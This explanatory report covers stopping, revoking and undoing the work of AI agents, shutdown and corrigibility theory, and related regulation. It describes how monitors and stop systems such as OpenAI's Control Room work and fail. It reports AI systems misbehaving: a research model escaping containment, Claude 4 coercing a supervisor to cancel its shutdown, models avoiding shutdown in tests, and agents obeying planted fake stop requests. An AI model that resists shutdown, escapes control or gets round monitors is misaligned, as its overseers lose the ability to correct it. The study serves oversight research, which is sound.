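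A model reviewer also lacks information that only the user has. In an example from Brigham and colleagues, someone emails an agent asking for the details of a family reunion. The sender may or may not be a relative, and the reviewer can't tell which from the text of the email. It will sometimes be wrong if it guesses, but always asking the user would bring back the prompts it was supposed to remove.

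Human reviewers and classifiers also make different kinds of errors. A tired manager may miss one fraudulent invoice and catch the next, whereas a classifier with a blind spot may pass every invoice of the same kind, and an attacker can find that blind spot by trial and error. Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Personal review is more likely to work if the reviewer sees a handful of prompts a week instead of fifty in an afternoon.

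## Stopping a running agent and undoing its work

When a bad action gets past a reviewer, stopping the agent can still limit the damage. Closing its chat window is rarely enough, because the agent may already have started other processes.

### What a stop has to reach

Suppose the office manager discovers that the purchasing agent is buying the wrong laptops. The agent has already sent Acme an order, scheduled another for the evening, started a script that emails suppliers, and called a sub-agent to arrange delivery.

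| Part | What happens if the stop misses it | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The model keeps proposing new actions | Refuse the agent's requests to the model |
| Running programs | The script keeps emailing suppliers | End the process on the computer that runs it |
| Credentials | Any surviving copy of the agent can still place orders | Revoke its tokens and change its passwords |
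| Sub-agents | The delivery agent books a van | Stop every agent that belongs to the same job |
| Queued jobs | The second order goes out that evening | Delete the job from the schedule |
| Requests already sent | Acme ships the wrong laptops | Ask Acme to cancel |

The firm can do most of this itself, but only Acme can cancel an order it has received. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. A stop mechanism can miss sub-agents because it halts only those on record, so the software should register each one before it starts.

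### Where the time goes

Stopping an agent involves detecting a problem, deciding whether it is serious, ordering a stop, carrying out the order and cleaning up. An incident at OpenAI shows that a stop can be delayed even after a problem is detected. On 20 September 2026, a research model got past the restrictions meant to keep its training environment off the internet. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but didn't. The run continued for another two and a half hours, about 90% of the total delay, until someone stopped it manually.

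Detection takes time because a single action often looks harmless. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month before the incident, describes fast detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it writes. They pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern.

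Deciding whether to stop an agent takes time because acting on a false alarm can interrupt legitimate work. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI notifies its safety, security and research teams, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because the teams pause the activity when they are unsure. But if both steps took the full 30 minutes, an agent could run for an hour after the system detected the problem, even if the halt were instantaneous.

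An order to stop an agent may have to wait for someone who has the means to give it. Summer Yue, for example, could not use her phone to stop her email agent. An agent may also keep running after the order is given if the software checks for a stop only between steps or relies on a stored copy of an earlier permission.

Rate limits cap how much an agent can do during these delays. With the token bucket described earlier, which holds five purchases and adds two an hour, an agent that ran for two hours and 48 minutes could make at most ten purchases.

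### OpenAI's pause and Control Room

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that before resuming, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more adversarial testing. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI planned to start a fresh run rather than continue training the model involved. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to have to pause again.

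In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that monitoring models examine a job's reasoning and actions, then either raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't.

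Stopping a job should take at most 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it covers until the service returns. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and is being extended to other research. OpenAI also now halts a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

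Control Room addresses the part of the sequence that failed in September, but the file-deleting coding agent, at its alleged speed, would still delete about 16,000 files in 35 seconds. Cutting off the model also does not stop a script that is already running, because the script can finish without further input from the model.

Few companies seem to publish stop times of this kind, and OpenAI's is self-reported and covers its research systems. A firm could measure its own stop time in a drill by starting a harmless test agent with a sub-agent and a queued job, triggering an alert without warning the staff on duty, and timing each stage. The drill would also reveal an automatic shutdown that doesn't fire.

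### Pausing, ending and cutting off access

"Stop" can mean several things, and the best choice depends on what has gone wrong:

| Method | What it does | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent keeps its place but takes no new steps | The alert may be false | Prices and approvals go out of date |
| Graceful stop | The agent or another program completes or cancels the current step, then ends | The work is routine and nothing urgent is wrong | A faulty agent keeps acting while it winds down |
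| Hard stop | The software ends the process at once | Harm is under way | Work is left half-finished, and records of it may be lost |
| Withdrawal of credentials | Other services refuse the agent's requests | The firm cannot reach every copy of the agent | The agent keeps the data it has already read |

A "pause" command can be ambiguous about work already in progress. UK AISI's *Control Channel* documents commands for Inspect, the institute's software for testing models. The ordinary pause command stops new work from starting, and a separate option also pauses tests already under way. Another command, "drain", starts no new tests and lets those in progress finish. An office manager who presses "pause" needs to know whether it covers an order the agent is already placing.

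A firm can also combine methods. It might revoke the purchasing agent's permission to place orders, pause the agent while someone examines its work, and end the process later. Shavit and colleagues likewise distinguish halting one category of actions, for example by revoking financial credentials, from shutting down the agent. A separate cleanup program would need its own credentials, which could allow it to cancel orders but not place them.

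All these mechanisms need to sit outside the agent, for the same reason that enforced limits are more reliable than prompted ones. A stop request typed into a chat may also go unread until a long step has finished. Even a cooperative agent could disable a stop mechanism by accident. For example, a coding agent told to free up memory might close a monitoring program it didn't recognise. The agent's account should therefore have no permission to change the stop mechanism.

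Sometimes a user is unable or unwilling to stop a harmful agent. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the company running the system and the operator of the data centre should also be able to shut the agent down. Those companies would then have to know roughly which agents they host, and collecting that information could threaten users' privacy.

### What a stop cannot settle

If the firm revokes the purchasing agent's access to a supplier database, the agent can no longer read the database. But the firm needs other controls for data the agent has already copied into its notes, and the firm cannot take back anything the agent has sent to another company.

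A stop can also leave the firm unsure whether an action went through. If the connection fails just after the agent orders 12 laptops, revoking its permission prevents another attempt but does not show whether Acme accepted the first order. Zhou and Zhang advise treating the purchase as possibly complete until the supplier confirms the outcome, much as ToolFence does with payments.

The identifiers that prevent duplicate orders are less reliable with agents than in ordinary software, because an agent may react to a timeout by changing its plan, perhaps by splitting the order into two lots of six or switching to Northgate. The new requests don't match the old identifier, so neither supplier recognises them as a repeat. A shared budget still helps, because if the firm's software counts the first 12 laptops as possibly bought, another 12 would exceed the limit of 20.

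### Withdrawing one grant without breaking others

Withdrawing access becomes complicated when agents share helpers. Suppose the purchasing agent and an IT support agent have each authorised the same price-comparison agent, which uses a currency-conversion agent. If the manager withdraws the purchasing agent's grant and the software cancels everything downstream of it, the IT agent loses two helpers it is still authorised to use.

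*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls this over-revocation. The opposite error, under-revocation, leaves an agent with access it should have lost. This can happen if the currency-conversion agent belongs to another company and the firm's software cancels access only within the firm.

VERA treats the grants as a network, G. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken chain of valid grants connects it to a trusted starting point, such as the firm's administrator. Let reach(G) be the set of all agents with such a chain. When someone withdraws a grant e, the agents that should lose authority are:

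reach(G) − reach(G without e)

In the example, the IT agent's grant still connects both helpers to the administrator, so neither loses authority. If the purchasing agent's grant had been the only one connecting them, both would lose their authority, even if one belonged to another company. Each organisation signs its grants and withdrawals, so others can check the result without consulting a central service.

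When someone withdraws several grants at once, the software must calculate the combined effect. If the manager withdraws the purchasing agent's grant and the IT agent's grant together, both helpers lose authority. Software that considered each withdrawal separately would leave both helpers running, because it would find that the other grant still supported them. In tests on random networks, adding up separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. This error is most likely to matter in an emergency, when someone wants to withdraw many grants at once.

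Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems. They then replayed the recorded access grants and withdrew some of them. In the 320 cases where a shared agent still had another valid grant, VERA always preserved the agent's access, while cancelling everything downstream always removed it. In all 880 cases where the effects of a withdrawal crossed an organisational boundary, cancelling only within one organisation left some agents with access they should have lost.

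These results mostly confirm that the software follows its own rule, because the researchers used that rule to define the correct answer. The rule also doesn't suit every withdrawal. If an attacker has taken over the price-comparison agent, the firm should revoke all the agent's access, whoever granted it. And if a payment agent needs authority from both purchasing and finance, losing either should stop it.

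VERA determines who should lose access but does not send that decision to the services that must enforce it. If an agent performs v actions a minute, services store its permission for t minutes, and a withdrawal takes d minutes to arrive, the agent can perform up to v(t + d) actions after it should have stopped. At two actions a minute, with permission stored for five minutes and a one-minute delay, the agent can perform up to 12 actions.

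### Undoing the work

Recovery is easiest when the agent's changes have not yet taken effect. A coding agent can work on a copy of a project, and a purchasing agent can prepare a basket without submitting it. If someone stops the agent, the firm discards the copy or the basket. Staging changes this way does not work for a phone call, or for any task where the agent needs a real response before it can continue.

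Snapshots, which are saved copies of files or a database at a particular time, let a firm restore what an agent has changed. The firm has to keep them for longer than it might take to stop the agent. If a firm took hourly snapshots and kept only the last two, it would have no copy from before the agent started once the agent had run unchecked for two hours and 48 minutes. Restoring a snapshot also erases legitimate work that people have done since it was taken. The agent must not have permission to delete the snapshots.

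Snapshots of the firm's own files do not reverse events at other companies. Those need compensating actions, which are new actions meant to offset earlier ones. A sequence of steps that each have a compensating action is called a saga, and after a failure the software normally works backwards through it. For the laptop order, the steps might be:

| Agent's step | Compensating action | What may remain |
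|---|---|---|
| Reserve $17,400 of the budget | Release the money | Nothing |
| Order 12 laptops | Cancel or return them for a refund | A restocking fee |
| End the lease on the old laptops | Ask the leasing company to reinstate it | A higher price, or a refusal |
| Send staff addresses to the courier | Ask the courier to delete them | Copies the firm does not know about |

Shavit and colleagues recommend preparing fallback procedures in case an agent is interrupted. In their example, someone stops an agent that has invited two of a meeting's five participants, and a prepared script tells those two that the meeting may not take place. They acknowledge that such fallbacks become harder to maintain as tasks grow more complex, and that some might need another agent to carry them out.

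Some effects, such as a leaked document, have no compensating action, though a firm can occasionally make the disclosed information useless. TechSpot reports that an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's GitHub token in a public project. The token's owner can revoke it so that copies no longer work, but a patient whose medical record leaks has no such option. Shavit and colleagues suggest that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need prior approval. A firm following this suggestion could let an agent edit a backed-up document freely but require approval before it emails the document to anyone outside the firm.

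### When stopping does damage

Stopping an agent partway through a task can be worse than letting it finish. If someone halts the purchasing agent after it has ended the old lease but before it has bought replacements, staff may have no laptops. A payroll agent stopped halfway through 400 payments leaves 200 people unpaid. Designers can reduce this risk by marking safe stopping points, such as just before the agent ends the lease. Waiting for a safe point gives a faulty agent more time to do damage, so the operator also needs a way to stop it immediately in an emergency.

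Stopping also takes time and computing power. OpenAI wrote in August that stronger security for its research had caused "great cost and delays", and that many jobs were still paused until it could move them to more secure systems. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of the model computing being monitored. A research company bears most of this burden itself, so Control Room can refuse every request when it breaks down. An outage delays experiments but probably harms nobody outside the company.

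The same design could be dangerous in a system that other people rely on. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a malfunctioning agent that is still helping in a life-threatening emergency. They also warn that an agent could become like the banking system or the electric grid, which nobody can shut down without severe consequences. An operator can remain able to stop the agent by having a simpler program or trained staff ready to take over. A hospital that uses an agent to order medicines, for instance, needs people who still know which suppliers to call and have the authority to place an order.

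## Whether an agent has reason to accept being stopped

A coding agent might close a monitoring program by accident. A more capable agent might also have a reason to do it deliberately, since a stopped agent cannot finish its task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so an agent can have this reason without a survival instinct. Suppose the purchasing agent has a 98% chance of getting the laptops if nobody interferes, and a 10% chance that the manager stops it first. Its overall chance is 88.2%, and preventing the stop would raise that to 98%.

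The shutdown problem is how to build an agent that does its job well and still lets people stop it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a formal version of the argument that agents have reason to avoid being stopped. In this version, an agent can enter one of two rooms or a state of permanent shutdown. Across many possible goals, the best policy tends to avoid shutdown because shutting down closes off every later option.

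Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the claim that agents would resist being stopped even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe for humanity. Thorstad argues that an agent may have several goals, one of which may be to do what people ask. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. This objection leaves open whether an agent would ignore an ordinary stop during an ordinary task.

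### Why rewarding compliance misfires

The obvious solution is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses a stop button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved that this fails if the reward is too small or too large. Suppose the purchasing agent earns 10 points for finishing its order, and there is a 30% chance that the manager presses the button. At the cost of one point from its score for the order, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected scores are:

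| Reward for stopping | Leave the button alone | Discourage a stop | Provoke a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row, and that balance is fragile. If a bargain doubled the value of finishing, a reward of 10 would be too small and the agent would again discourage people from stopping it. A reward that is too large may be worse, because an agent that cannot press its own button might do something harmful to make people press it.

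Soares and colleagues examined a correction called utility indifference, which recalculates the reward so that the agent expects the same score whether or not someone presses the stop button. The agent then won't sacrifice any reward to influence the button, even to keep it working. If it were writing software to control building machinery, it would not spend any effort on making the machines respond to a stop command.

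The correction also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a reason to arrange its own shutdown. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent calculates an expected score of 10. It therefore builds the device, and would do the same for other kinds of bad news.

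Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevents nor provokes the press, builds only agents that also shut down, and otherwise does its job. They called an agent that cooperates with correction "corrigible". *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward added up over time can secure all five properties across a class of environments that includes the option of tampering with the reward.

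### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model an agent that aims to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. The agent can act immediately, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off for a score of zero. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off.

Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a bulk order that would be worth +10 to the firm with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of:

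0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

A perfect overseer would allow the good order and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of order it is, deferring is worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only when e is below one third. With a less reliable overseer, an agent that cares only about the firm's interests does better by bypassing the overseer.

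In this model, deferring can be worse for the agent than acting at once only if the overseer wrongly stops good orders. If a careless manager approves everything, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting at once, so the agent has no reason to avoid the approval gate, although the gate no longer protects the firm.

The result also depends heavily on how uncertain the agent is. If it thinks the order is 99% likely to be good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it defers only to an overseer who errs less than about 2% of the time. The agent people most need to correct, one that is confidently wrong, therefore has the least reason to let them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later reformulation, likewise notes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain and knows the person to be irrational.

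Sometimes an agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. They also found that an agent is less useful if it is made more uncertain than the evidence justifies, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) says that the original paper's assumptions about the agent's beliefs and the person's mistakes are typically unrealistic. It works out the agent's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. Hudson (2025) raises a more basic objection in *Corrigibility Transformation*, which is that the game assumes the agent already tries to maximise what the person wants, and nobody knows how to ensure that.

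Soares and colleagues raised a related worry a year before the game appeared. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them, because it is uncertain only about the facts and not about how its designers defined the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap. If the agent can learn what people want in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

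### Learning from interruptions

An agent can learn to avoid interruptions without understanding what a switch is, because interruptions reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The operator wanted to protect the robot from rain but has taught it to neglect the more important job of carrying boxes in.

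Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour instead of as a feature of its world. Whether the robot still learns the wrong lesson depends on how it updates its estimate of an action's value. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, move the estimate towards different targets:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

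Here γ sets how much later rewards count. If the operator forces the robot indoors, Sarsa includes the forced move in its estimate, so going outside looks worse. Q-learning instead uses the best move available, whatever the robot was made to do, and in the long run it learns the same values as it would without interruptions. Sarsa needs only a small change, using a move drawn from the robot's normal behaviour in place of the forced one.

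The proofs for these two algorithms assume a finite world in which the robot keeps trying every action in every situation, so interruptions cannot be certain from the start, although their probability can approach 1 over time. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly train language models with such methods, so the proofs offer little reassurance about today's agents. Hudson adds that the approach works only if the agent's picture of the world leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signal.

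*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning together. It says that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge" and that the hard part is training agents not to avoid it. OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown in September 2026 suggests that installing a kill switch is harder than the paper implies.

### Agents that don't mind when they stop

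*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent prefers buying 20 laptops in an hour to buying 10, but has no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run. Thornley shows that, with some further conditions, an agent trained this way ignores its own influence on how long it runs.

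Suppose an agent is equally likely to have a short run worth 5 or a long run worth 20. It can raise the chance of the long run to 90% by giving up one unit of value whichever run occurs. An ordinary maximiser accepts, because this raises its expected value from 12.5 to 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 19 = 17.5. Thornley's agent declines, because it compares the short runs with each other (5 against 4) and the long runs with each other (20 against 19). It can still invest for the future, for example by choosing $3 later over $1 now despite a small risk of being stopped in between.

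Thornley admits that ignoring the risk of a stop can make an agent reckless. In one example, honest work earns $1 now and very probably another $100 later. Stealing earns $2 now but carries a 99% chance of a shutdown before the $100 arrives. Honest work is worth $100 on average and stealing only $3, yet the agent steals, because stealing pays $1 more whether or not the shutdown comes. Thornley replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down afterwards. That helps if the $2 can be recovered, but much less if the act is irreversible.

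Thorstad argues that this approach makes agents forgo useful work. In a small simulated world, an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button that extends the run and collect two. An agent trained this way chooses between the short and long runs at random, and would do so even if the long run offered a thousand coins. In practice, an agent can rarely be sure how long it will run, and Thornley's theory allows it to make definite choices when it is unsure. But the agent still gives no weight to extending a run, even when its user would want it to.

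Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested the training method on simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, and Cullen and colleagues (2026) applied it to two small language models in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*. The method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. On 500 new multiple-choice questions, the average probability of paying to influence a shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. Paying was the most likely answer to more than half the questions before training, and to 1% or fewer afterwards.

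This is encouraging for a first attempt, but answering a question about a shutdown is very different from facing one in the middle of a job. Llama also became less likely to influence a shutdown in cases where, according to the theory, it should. According to a comment published with the results, the approach alone does not guarantee that an agent won't create sub-agents that keep working.

Hudson uses a different method, based on giving the agent a free option to refuse a stop. Suppose reaching a target is worth 10 points, the direct route carries a 50% chance of a stop request, and a detour to disable such requests costs one point. Hudson's transformation scores each action as if the agent had refused, then adds a small bonus, here 0.1, for accepting:

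| Action | Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse a stop | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept a stop | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refuse a stop | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept a stop | 9 | 9.1 |

The best action is now to go straight to the target and accept a stop if one comes. Because the agent can refuse a stop freely, it gains nothing from a detour to prevent the request, so the designer doesn't have to list every way of preventing one. The agent also receives its whole reward as soon as it chooses, so it gains nothing more by surviving longer. The impossibility result in *Core Safety Values* therefore doesn't apply, since it concerns rewards added up over time.

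Hudson proves that accepting stops this way does not reduce the agent's performance before a stop request arrives. But the method gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking stop requests when it can do so without giving anything up, and it assumes that training instils the transformed goal. Hudson tested it in small simulated worlds and, with language models, only by changing the prompt.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest the opposite approach of giving the agent shutdown as its goal. An agent that escaped control would then switch itself off. They discuss the objection from Soares and colleagues that such an agent might manipulate people into stopping it, but think the problem is not very serious.

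### How language models respond

None of these theories predicts what a particular language model will do, because nobody knows exactly what goals its training has given it. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, which reports the model's safety tests, described a test in which the model tried to coerce a supervisor into cancelling its shutdown. The scenario was fictional and the model is now old, but the test showed that a language model can try to prevent its own shutdown without anyone telling it to.

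Thorstad also discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would lead to a shutdown. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the instruction applied even if complying interfered with the task reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

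Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in July 2025 that ambiguous instructions might explain such results. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, and might reasonably have been unsure which mattered more. Resistance disappeared when the researchers told three leading models exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they gave a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace the model.

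The ambiguity explanation fits the finding that small changes in wording have large effects, and it makes a drive for self-preservation less likely. It is less reassuring for anyone who has to stop an agent quickly, because an agent that misunderstands the order and carries on does the same damage as one that refuses. Most real stop orders will be short and urgent, as Summer Yue's were to her email agent.

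In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) removed one source of ambiguity by letting the agent check a digital signature on the stop request. They inserted a request at various points in recorded programming sessions and noted what seven models did next. Over 63,000 tests, models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and in 1.4% in sessions with real developers.

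In an earlier set of runs, the researchers gave the models no way to check a request. They also hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the models read during a task, where the right response is to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Obeyed a fake request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
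| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5's drop from 23% to zero suggests that much of what looks like resistance is reasonable suspicion of an unsigned message. The models that stopped most readily without a check also tended to be the easiest to fool, so an attacker could halt them with a line of planted text. Training a model to obey every stop request would make that attack easier.

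Doubt about who sent the request cannot explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 61% came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. Those cases made up a little under 1% of all responses in those sessions. Some models said that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 received a message warning that its budget was almost gone and ordering it to stop, and took this as a reason to hurry. These stated reasons may not be the real causes, but they suggest excessive attention to the task more than fear of shutdown.

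The wording of the request also mattered. In the developer sessions, models failed to stop after 2.7% of plain requests to stop, but after 0.3% of messages saying the task had been cancelled. Unlike a plain request to stop, a cancellation removes the reason to continue. The office manager would therefore do well to write "the laptop order is cancelled, so stop now".

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. The developer sessions were harder for two judge models to identify as tests than the benchmark tasks were, and the failure rate in those sessions fell between the two benchmark rates. The tests also record only the response to a single request, and the benchmark versions did not carry out the models' commands. Biyani and colleagues did not test whether an agent would try to prevent a stop request, so an agent that talked its operator out of sending one would score as fully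 compliant.

### Relying on cooperation

A 1.4% failure rate is poor for an emergency control, though it would be good for most office software. A firm that sent 1,000 stop orders a year would see about 14 fail, and these might well be concentrated in the cases where the agent was most fixed on its task. Without a signature check, most of the models that failed to stop carried on working without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator should treat silence as a failure to stop.

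Software outside the agent can check the signature and cut off the agent's model, tools and credentials without waiting for the agent to answer. This solves both problems in the table, because the agent cannot ignore a genuine stop, and a fake stop in a supplier's email has no effect. Cooperation is still useful for a graceful stop, because a purchasing agent can report which orders are in progress and which sub-agents it has called.

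An agent's cooperation matters more before anyone orders it to stop than after. People decide whether to stop an agent based on what they can see, so an agent that hid its mistakes or misreported its progress could avoid being stopped without tampering with the stop mechanism. Independent evidence, such as suppliers' confirmations, reduces this risk, but the firm cannot remove it entirely when the agent does work that nobody else there knows how to check.

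## How laws, official guidance and company rules state the requirements

A firm needs controls outside the agent because it cannot rely on the agent to cooperate, but few laws yet require such controls. The EU has adopted a duty of human oversight, but it does not apply until December 2027. Most of the detailed requirements are in voluntary guidance, and AI companies have written further rules for their own models.

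### Who has to comply

The EU's duty is in Article 14 of its AI Act, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the consolidated wording of 27 July 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its guidance with five other agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. IMDA revised its framework in May 2026, four months after the first version, using feedback from more than 60 companies. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces a list of ten risks from OWASP, a non-profit group that catalogues software security weaknesses. Microsoft's draft code covers the models it develops itself. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is 37 pages long and should guide development from 2027.

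| Text | Date | Whom it addresses | Does it bind? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, EU AI Act | 2024, start dates amended July 2026 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Yes, from December 2027 | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |
| Five Eyes guidance | 1 May 2026 | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | No | No outside body |
| IMDA framework | January 2026, version 1.5 in May | Organisations that deploy agents | No | No outside body |
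| OWASP list | 9 December 2025 | Developers and security teams | No | No outside body |
| Microsoft's draft code | 14 September 2026 | Microsoft's own models | No, still a draft | Microsoft |

Article 14 covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, and AI inside products such as medical devices can also be high-risk. An agent that screened job applicants would probably be in this class, but the office manager's purchasing agent would not, however much money it could spend.

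The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, and to a heavier compliance burden than expected. Systems on the market by the start date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers often replace the model inside an agent several times a year, so whether an existing agent has to comply can depend on whether regulators count a new model as a significant change.

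Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the EU's separate machinery regulation, so the maker of an agent that controls a factory robot should eventually find the oversight duty there.

A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office will directly supervise some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the provider complies.

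### The wording on each control

The next table leaves out Microsoft's draft, which governs how a model behaves. The other four texts mostly concern the system around the model and the people who run it.

| Text | Bounded objective | Least privilege | Rate limits and budgets | Human override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Refers only to the system's "intended purpose" | Nothing | Nothing | People must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system |
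| Five Eyes guidance | "Clear, constrained objectives" with "do-not-do" rules | The minimum for the task, with a fresh check on each request | "Rate-limit components" to interrupt long-running tasks | No high-impact action without prior approval |
| IMDA framework | Fixed procedures for routine work | The minimum tools and data, and never more than the authorising person has | "Rate limits to prevent excessive tool use" | Approval of high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and a way to take agents offline |
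| OWASP list | The least autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires | Least privilege for tools and identities | Ceilings on use, and circuit breakers | Approval of high-impact actions |

### Oversight: much on approval, little on stopping

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

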